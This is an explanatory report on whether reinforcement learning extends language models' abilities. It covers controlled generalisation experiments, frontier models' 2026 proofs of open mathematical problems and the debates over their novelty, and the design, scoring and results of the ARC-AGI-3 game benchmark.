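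Models trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short test tasks within eight attempts, but only 0.8% of medium-length ones and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples to the training data raised the medium-length score to 52%. The effect on long tasks was smaller. A model trained on all the short and medium-length examples solved 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

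The researchers then varied how much of the pretraining data showed good planning, and compared GRPO with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model makes its own attempt, and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training reduces the total difference:

loss = Σₜ D(pₜ ∥ qₜ)

Here pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at token t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Like DAgger in robotics, this method corrects the learner in situations its own actions created. It also lets the student learn from failed attempts.

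The table shows average success per attempt over short, middle and long tests, after further training on long tasks.

| Planning patterns in pretraining | Before | After GRPO | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| 4 good, 4 poor | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| 4 good, 8 poor | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

When the pretraining data were good, neither method helped. With an even mixture of good and poor data, both helped, probably by making the good patterns more common. With mostly poor data, GRPO failed on long tasks, but using it on short tasks raised the average to 22.6%. This fits the missing-rewards explanation, because the model could succeed at short tasks often enough to learn from them.

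Distillation also had drawbacks. With the even mixture, the GRPO model solved 55% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46% for the distilled model, whose answers had become less varied. Distilling from a teacher that had learned different recipes damaged what the student already knew. The method also needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it can't by itself explain how the most capable model would improve.

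Cai and colleagues use a teacher much more sparingly. They sample 256 attempts at each problem to find where a model stops succeeding, then give it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary. They then train the model with GRPO on a range of problems, including enough solvable ones to produce rewards. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. This shows that the boundary can move on ordinary mathematics, but the teacher's solutions may account for some of the gain, since distillation alone can raise pass@k.

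A step-by-step reward doesn't require a teacher. Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer, which raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Their program could check each step because it had generated the problems, but most real problems don't come with such a checker.

### Whether the results apply to frontier models

None of these studies confirms the small-scale results on a frontier model. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the fully controlled experiment on the edge of competence used models hundreds of times smaller. Repeating that experiment at frontier scale would require access to a leading company's base model and pretraining data, and the computing power to vary the training.

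Some of the findings should carry over better than others. A group of failures gets zero advantage whatever the model's size, though a stronger base model has its edge of competence at harder problems. But the 1% exposure threshold comes from one small model and one kind of word problem, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether Yue and colleagues' negative result holds for the largest training runs. They found that making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved performance at high k, but the base model still did better. They leave open whether models from much larger runs would overtake it, and suggest that models may need better ways to explore, or repeated interaction with an environment, to find solutions that pretraining makes very unlikely.

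## Problems that need a method the model was not taught

Some problems can't be solved by any method a model has practised, however accurately the model applies it. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on one method has done little to help small models find another. Yet in 2026 much larger models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. It is easier to check that those solutions are correct than to tell whether they needed new methods or only a new combination of old ones.

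### When the practised method stops working

Sun and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GRPO on 1,000 OMEGA problems in each setting. They then tested the three kinds of generalisation separately.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did fairly well at exploratory generalisation, which means using the same method on harder problems. On logic-grid puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 percentage points on familiar difficulty levels and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 and 8 points. It was weaker at compositional generalisation. It often scored above 69% on two skills separately, but usually improved only slightly on problems that needed both.

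The transformative problems look like the training problems but need a different approach. In one setting, the model practises on polynomial equations that have a fraction or whole number as a root. It can list the possible roots from the first and last coefficients and try each one. A test problem is then:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The trick is to substitute x = t + a/t and choose a so that most of the terms cancel. After expansion, the coefficient of t³ is 5a + 10 and the coefficient of t is 10a² + 30a + 20. Both are zero when a = −2, and so are the coefficients of 1/t and 1/t³. That leaves:

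t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

Writing u for t⁵ and multiplying through by u gives u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u is 8 or −4. Both values lead to the same real root, x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), which is about 0.196. (The paper's hint describes a quadratic in t², apparently a slip for t⁵.)

Reinforcement learning barely helped with problems that needed a new method. Accuracy on them stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. It rose by 10 points in one, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier test problems. In another, which asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy rose by 56 points on the type of problem the model had practised but fell from 70% to about 40% on those that needed a new method.

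The matrix result is the most informative, because the model could already solve most of those problems before training. Practice on a routine method seems to have made it less likely to use whatever had worked before. GRPO doesn't preserve alternatives to an approach that already earns reward. OMEGA is therefore good evidence that narrow training doesn't make a model more flexible and can make it less flexible. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the methods altogether, since algebra textbooks teach substitutions like the one above.

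Sun and colleagues also tested four larger reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but only on harder versions of standard problems and without training them. In R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the text on the easiest problems to under 40% on the hardest, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The calculations R1 did carry out were mostly correct. So R1 tended to abandon a familiar method once it became laborious, even when the method would still have worked.

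### A long plateau and a sudden jump

*RL Grokking Recipe*, a study by several of the same researchers, applies similar tests to programming, using a benchmark called DELTA. One part of DELTA adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot according to the colours it finds. A typical task is to accept only robots whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither was in any model's pretraining data.

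Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the pattern-finding puzzles in 128 attempts each. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, it learned nothing, because every attempt failed. They then gave partial credit, so that a program passing 12 of 20 tests would earn 0.6. The model soon passed more tests but still produced almost no complete solutions.

The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This resembles grokking, in which a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly generalises after much more training. Anyone who had stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

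This is clear evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from no successes in 128 attempts to near-perfect performance. Partial credit apparently brought the puzzles to the edge of the model's competence. But it is less clear that the model discovered a new method. The standard way to find a pattern in a string is to track how much of the pattern has matched, with one state for each stage. Computer science courses teach this, and a Manufactoria factory can do it with one group of nodes per stage. The model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language, which is a smaller achievement than discovering a new method.

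Partial credit also failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the model never produced a complete solution. Training on a related pattern-matching task led to near-mastery of the pattern-finding puzzles, but training on an equally difficult number-comparison task did not.

In DELTA's other main test, a model must write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and returns their positions at a given time. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 basic problems for each of six features, such as gravity or a rotating container. Here too, success jumped after about 200 training steps.

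| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | Near 0% |

Results on the combinations were much better than on OMEGA's. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes this to the structure of programs, since code for a moving container and code for gravity can often go into one program with little change. Combining two mathematical strategies may require a new idea about how they fit together.

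The last row is harder to interpret. In one example of qualitatively new motion, a ball starts in a position from which it bounces straight up and down forever. According to the paper, such cases require the model to discover new invariants, quantities that stay constant during the motion. But a correct general simulator should handle a repeating path like any other, so some of these failures could come from programs that handle unusual collisions badly rather than from a missing insight.

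The models in both training experiments were small. DELTA also tested GPT-5 without further training, and it solved only about 30% of the basic problems with several containers. That result is a poor guide to what leading models can do in late 2026, because they are far stronger. The main evidence about them comes from research mathematics.

### Solutions to open problems

Problems with known answers no longer distinguish the best models very well. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. However, the people who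 wrote the problems already knew how to solve them, so a model could do well by combining published techniques.

An open problem is a stricter test because no solution exists to memorise. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that OpenAI says almost all came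 from one agent and one prompt.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and repaired 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Other results also depend on manuscripts from the same release. The claimed solution of a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, relies on two other unconfirmed manuscripts.

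As of late November, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs contained errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had not yet passed review. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

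The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger, and says that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's proof has a Lean version with a short statement that is easy to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

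Alpöge's proof, with 17 million lines of Lean code, is an extreme example of a long problem. If a model wrote each line with 99.9999% accuracy and nothing caught its mistakes, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about 1 in 24 million. A checker that rejects faulty lines lets the model correct them before it continues. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable check on every step.

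A Lean check shows only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, so someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this for the Riemann hypothesis by comparing the theorem with a definition that experts had already examined. A readable paper may also describe a different argument from the one in the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but someone who read only the paper would be judging the originality of a different proof.

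### How the unit distance conjecture fell

One earlier proof is short enough that mathematicians have examined it closely. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, presents a simplified version of the argument.

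The best arrangements had come from a square grid. Two points on a grid of whole numbers are √65 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical separations add up to 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into unit distances.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Using only 5 gives 8 neighbours, and multiplying 65 by the next such prime, 17, gives 32. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs many more points. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

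The model found a family of arrangements that do. Will Sawin, one of the nine, estimates that the gain is about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder. Since 2^0.014 is about 1.01, the number of pairs grows roughly as n^1.014. An upper bound from 1984 is about n^(4/3), so the problem isn't fully solved.

The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A prime such as 5 is useful because it splits in this system as (2 + i)(2 − i). Number theorists study many larger systems in which primes can split further. Alon and colleagues say that the proof relies crucially on ideas that can be attributed, at least in retrospect, to three groups of researchers. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of ever larger number systems in which a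 standard measure of complexity, adjusted for size, stays bounded. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna built such towers in which many chosen primes split. Ellenberg and Venkatesh used small primes that split to limit how badly unique factorisation fails. Together, ideas like these make it possible to gain more from splitting primes with less of the drawback that limits the grid.

So the main ingredients existed, and their use on a question about points in a plane seems new. Mathematicians recognised the connection only after seeing the proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The model's original proof was valid, though human mathematicians improved it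 considerably.

One of the nine was more cautious about what it showed, because he could more easily imagine a model that lacked some essential mathematical ability finding a counterexample than a proof. His caution is reasonable, since a counterexample needs only one construction that works, while a proof of the conjecture would have had to rule out every possible arrangement. But it doesn't apply to most of the later results, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 from October.

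### Where the ideas came from

Other recent proofs build heavily on earlier work. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's results, on quantum parallel repetition. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI's proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes its limitations with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. The manuscript on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers meet certain conditions, but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

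In October, OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model's main achievement was carrying out an existing plan over more than a thousand pages, rather than devising a new method.

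Some claims of novelty were wrong or have been disputed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website about Erdős's questions. The model had found existing solutions that the site's owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by Astra and said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

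Models can also get ideas from their users. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Two mathematicians, including Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in its work on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. A model that was given the central idea has shown much less ability than one that found it unaided, though neither dispute affects whether the results are true. Outsiders usually can't see the prompts, and OpenAI published them for only ten of the October results.

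### What a successful proof is evidence of

If a model solves a problem that was really open, and nobody supplied the solution, it cannot have memorised the answer. But as with new olympiad problems, the methods may still be familiar, and a proof that joins familiar techniques is recombination, however surprising the result. So the lack of a published solution, which is the simplest argument for extrapolation, is not enough to establish it. The unit distance proof seems to be mostly recombination.

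The opposite argument, that such proofs show only search and recombination, is roughly right for the best-documented cases, but "only" understates how selective the search must be. Suppose a proof joins five techniques from a stock of 10,000. There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose them in order. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Even if a model could rule out a combination in 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens would cover just 20,000 combinations. The model must therefore have been very good at guessing which combinations were worth trying, an ability that may be much of what people mean by mathematical insight.

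The claim also becomes empty if one divides the steps finely enough, because every proof, like every computer program, then recombines a few basic operations. Sun and colleagues use Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example of combining known skills, which is OMEGA's second category, not its third. A more useful test is whether a proof contains a major technique that experts can't trace to earlier work.

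The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may eventually provide such a test, but until someone writes a readable account, it will be hard to say how much of the method is new. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with at least one specific idea, a choice of length for a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. But he had worked with Claude for months, so the proof wasn't the model's alone. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people had built.

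Witten suggests a clearer test, the mass gap, which is the unsolved part of the Yang–Mills problem. It has nothing like Balaban's work to build on, and he guesses that a solution is a long way off. If a model solved it soon, that would be much better evidence of a new method than completing an existing programme.

OpenAI published results for only about 9% of the problems it posed, though it may have left out some minor successes. If the unsolved problems are mostly ones for which experts know no promising technique, that would suggest a limit on what recombination can achieve. If they closely resemble the solved ones, the model may have been limited by computing time or luck. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve.

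These successes are consistent with the results from OMEGA. A small model that has just practised one technique on 1,000 problems tends to keep using it. A frontier model has learned from a far wider range of mathematics and can write millions of tokens, so it has time to drop an approach that isn't working. These differences probably explain much of the gap in results, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained the model for anyone to check.

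### Choosing questions and judging results

A model can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded. Most research has no such check, and someone has to decide which questions matter and whether an answer is good. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions that interest specialists, but it was also freer to choose ones its methods could answer.

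Agents have done worse on research that has no formal test of success. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Still, the contrast with mathematics is large. A simple explanation would be that these models can find unfamiliar ways to reach a goal when they have a reliable test of success, but are much less dependable when they have to judge success themselves.

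## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to find out both what its actions do and what its goal is, whereas a mathematical problem states what would count as a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* divides this task into four abilities: exploring, building a model that predicts the effects of actions, working out the goal, and planning a way to reach it.

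In the first two ARC benchmarks, the designers chose the examples from which a solver inferred the rule. Here the player has to collect its own evidence, and actions used for testing can't be used to reach the goal. Some tests narrow down the possible rules much faster than others. Suppose eight rules could explain what a key does, all equally likely. If each action rules out half of the remaining candidates, the player can identify the rule in three actions. If each action checks only one candidate, the player needs about 4.4 actions on average and as many as seven. The player may also lose a life by choosing a test badly.

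### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, which the ARC Prize Foundation built in its own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The game waits for the player's next action, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes complete by luck, and in one game random play wins it once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, and random play had to fail on all of them in tests of a million steps. The designers also had to give every game several mechanics, because a game that only scaled up one mechanic would mostly test how well a player handles length.

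The games require only basic knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers tried not to make the games resemble existing video games, and used the compression test described earlier to look for near-duplicates among the new games.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are for the foundation's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which made it much easier to train a model on tasks like those in the test.

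### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Participants received no instructions and had one attempt at each game. They earned a fixed fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

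The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest. The private games are harder than the public ones.

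LessWrong commentator momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, since the foundation published its criteria and had good reason to discard games that hardly anyone could solve. But the human standard is a composite, which assumes that every level is completed in the number of actions taken by a typical person who completed that level.

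### How the scoring works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. Each level that the model completes earns a score that depends on how many actions it took:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model takes and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level (or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even). If the baseline is 10 actions, a model scores 100% for the level if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and (10/100)², or 1%, if it takes 100. It scores zero if it doesn't complete the level.

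The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The April 2026 paper's text also sets the cap at 115%, but its formula limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%.

The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for about 5% of the score and the last for about 29%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. A model that completes only the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or about 71%, however few actions it takes. The final score is the average over all the games.

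Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without directly affecting its score, so the benchmark rewards thinking before acting.

### Why low scores are hard to read

Squaring can give quite different performances similar scores. A model that learned every game slowly, completing every level but taking four times as many actions as people, would score about 6%. A model that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score about 5%, despite having learned almost nothing beyond the tutorials.

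Official runs stop when a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because longer runs would cost too much. A model that needed ten times as many actions as a human would therefore score zero instead of the 1% in the worked example. *ARC-AGI-3* correctly calls the effect on scores negligible, since the lost credit is at most 4% of a level. But the limit also prevents anyone from finding out whether a slow model would eventually have completed the level and reached later ones, where it might have done better.

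Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.50%. There are 55 games of six levels each, and matching people on a single tutorial level adds about 0.09 percentage points. A model could therefore score 0.50% by matching people on about six tutorial levels, or by completing the tutorial level of every game with about three times as many actions as people take. Differences between models with scores this low may reflect only a few easy levels.

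momom2 argues that the scoring is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best human. This objection is weaker under the current rules. The foundation originally used the second-best player as its baseline and allowed no more than 100% for a level, but ARC Prize has since moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap. A model that takes 50% more actions than the median player now gets 44% for the level. The steep penalty still makes the score a poor measure of whether a model can learn a game *at all*.

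### From under 1% to most of the games

The following scores are for the semi-private games, with the foundation's standard harness.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 from the software company MindStudio. The whole rise happened between March and September 2026.

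The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that GPT-5.6 scored very high compared with other models and very low compared with people. The scoring formula partly explains this. A model that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a human would score 7.8%, and one that needed about 1.26 times as many would score 62.7%, so a steady improvement in efficiency can look like a sudden leap. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the standard harness also held GPT-5.6 Sol back by discarding its oldest observations in long games.

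Neither point accounts for Astra's average of 62.7%. Perfect play on the first four levels of a six-level game earns only 48%, so a model can't average 62.7% without completing many of the late levels, where it has to combine several rules. Random play never completed those levels in the designers' tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the latest score, 100%, in November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed it, but doesn't say which harness the model used. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between actions, so the new score is an improvement of 0.1 points if GPT-6.2 used the same harness, and 37 points if it used the standard one.

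TecStudio also reports user complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupts long tasks to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that learns small games efficiently will also be reliable in ordinary work.

### Where the earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize compared GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's moves with the reasoning the models wrote alongside them and found three common kinds of failure.

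In the first case, a model correctly noticed what an action had changed but inferred the wrong general rule. Suppose that pressing a key moves a blue block one cell to the right. The key might move all blue blocks, whichever block the player touched last, or every block that isn't against a wall. The observation fits all three rules, and a model that wrongly settles on the first will make bad plans as soon as a second blue block appears.

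In the second, the model mistook the game for another from its training data. This is concept shift, where knowledge that helps in a familiar game leads to wrong predictions in an unfamiliar one.

In the third, the model completed a level but didn't learn from its success. Completing a level gives the only clear evidence about the goal, and even that is often ambiguous. If the level ends as the player steps onto a red square while carrying a key, the goal may have been to reach the square, to bring the key there, or to collect every key. A careful player would use the start of the next level to find out which. These models often carried on as if they had learned nothing, which helps explain how a model can complete a tutorial and then get stuck.

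### How Astra solved the games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the current state and planning its moves. ARC Prize calls the result a symbolic world model.

A short line of notes can replace a picture of the whole grid. A full grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours takes 16,384 bits to record, but if a game consists of ten objects that can each be in any cell, their positions take only 120 bits. Written rules also let the model try out moves without making them. With four keys, there are over a million possible sequences of ten moves. A player could test only a tiny fraction of them in the game, but a player who knows the rules can discard most of them by reasoning.

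Astra's costs are consistent with this. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort, and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the maximum setting. The second run was cheaper because reasoning more per move let Astra finish in fewer moves, and so with fewer calls to the model. However, the benefit of more reasoning depends on the setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off when it used the harness that keeps its earlier reasoning.

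None of this proves that the written rules caused the high scores. A stronger model might write better rules and also play better for other reasons. The direct test would be to stop Astra from writing rules, leave everything else the same, and see how far its score falls.

### Fewer actions than people

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. According to R&D World, the 96% figure comes from a maximum-effort run with OpenAI's preferred harness and covers only the levels that Astra completed. The comparison therefore belongs with the scores of nearly 100%, not the 62.7%.

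Astra took half as many actions as people did, but some of this advantage probably reflects people having less reason to save actions, not Astra being better at learning from the same evidence. The participants earned money for completing games and nothing extra for completing them in few moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person a fraction of a second, while working out the answer in advance takes effort, so it is often sensible to press the key. A model needs another round of processing for each move and can reason for a long time between moves.

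The number of actions needed to *discover* a game's rules would be more informative than the total. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates, for each game, the fewest actions that a player who already understood it would need, and compares this with the best first attempts by people. The difference is roughly the number of actions those people used to explore. If Astra's totals are close to the minimum, it hardly explored at all. This may be because it chooses its experiments extremely well, or because it started with a good idea of what rules to expect.

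### Tables, predictions and programs

Astra is a closed model, so researchers can't easily find out how it came to build such descriptions. But they can build agents with explicit world models and see what each kind is good for.

The simplest kind is a record of what happened. In a preview competition in 2025, the second-placed entry built a map of the screens it had visited, with an arrow for each action that led from one to another. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, then favoured those actions. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed search, since they explored as much as they could to find a winning combination. Preview scores aren't comparable with the later ones, because the preview had far fewer games, but they show that an agent can make some progress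 by exploring systematically, with very little understanding of the game.

An agent that only records the states it has visited can't predict what will happen in states it hasn't reached, and its record grows quickly. On a 10 by 10 board with one moving piece and four keys, there are 400 combinations of position and key. With two pieces that move independently, there are about 40,000. A single rule, such as "the key moves the piece one cell unless a wall is in the way", covers all of them, including those the agent hasn't tried.

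Another approach is to train a language model to predict the next state of an environment, so that it stores a world model in its parameters. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* finds that such training helps on harder versions of the same games but not on different games. This is roughly what one would expect if the model learns the rules of particular games, since those rules still apply on a larger or harder board but not in a game that works differently. In a different game, the model has to find new rules, and it may never learn how to do that by predicting a known game.

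In a third approach, the agent writes its world model as a computer program while it plays. *Schema* (2026) is one example. The program takes a state and an action and returns the predicted next state. The agent runs it on every move made so far and revises it if any prediction differs from what happened. Once all the predictions match, the agent searches for a winning sequence inside the program, where trial moves don't affect the real game, and then plays that sequence in the real game. If the game departs from the prediction, the agent stops and revises the program again.

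A model can wrongly judge that a vague rule written in plain language fits the evidence, but a rule written as a program can be tested by running it and comparing the result with the recorded moves. This check is similar to using Lean in mathematics, except that Lean can establish that a proof is correct, while a program that matches every past move may still be wrong about the next one. For example, if pressing a key has always moved a piece to the right, a program in which it always does so will pass every check, even if the key works differently when the piece is carrying something. So the agent still has to choose actions that could prove its program wrong.

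The program also needs a goal to search for, and the recorded moves may not include one. Until the agent completes its first level, it has seen no example of winning, so it can have a perfect model of how everything moves without knowing where to move it.

### Whether practice on similar games explains the rise

A developer could train a model on huge numbers of generated games, as with the puzzles in the first two ARC benchmarks. These games would suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check whether a player has won. One would expect both the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% within a few months and Astra's low number of actions from a model that had practiced a lot.

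*ARC-AGI-3* anticipates this problem and counts training on generated lookalike games as overfitting, along with using harnesses that contain strategies written for the benchmark. The foundation doesn't report scores on the public games, since a program that replays human moves gets 100% on them. For official results, it tests models through the general-purpose interfaces their developers offer to everyone, and it aims to discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible".

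The foundation can refuse to use a special harness, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The private games protect well against memorised solutions, fairly well against practice on the 25 public games, and much less against practice on a huge variety of games that the developer invented.

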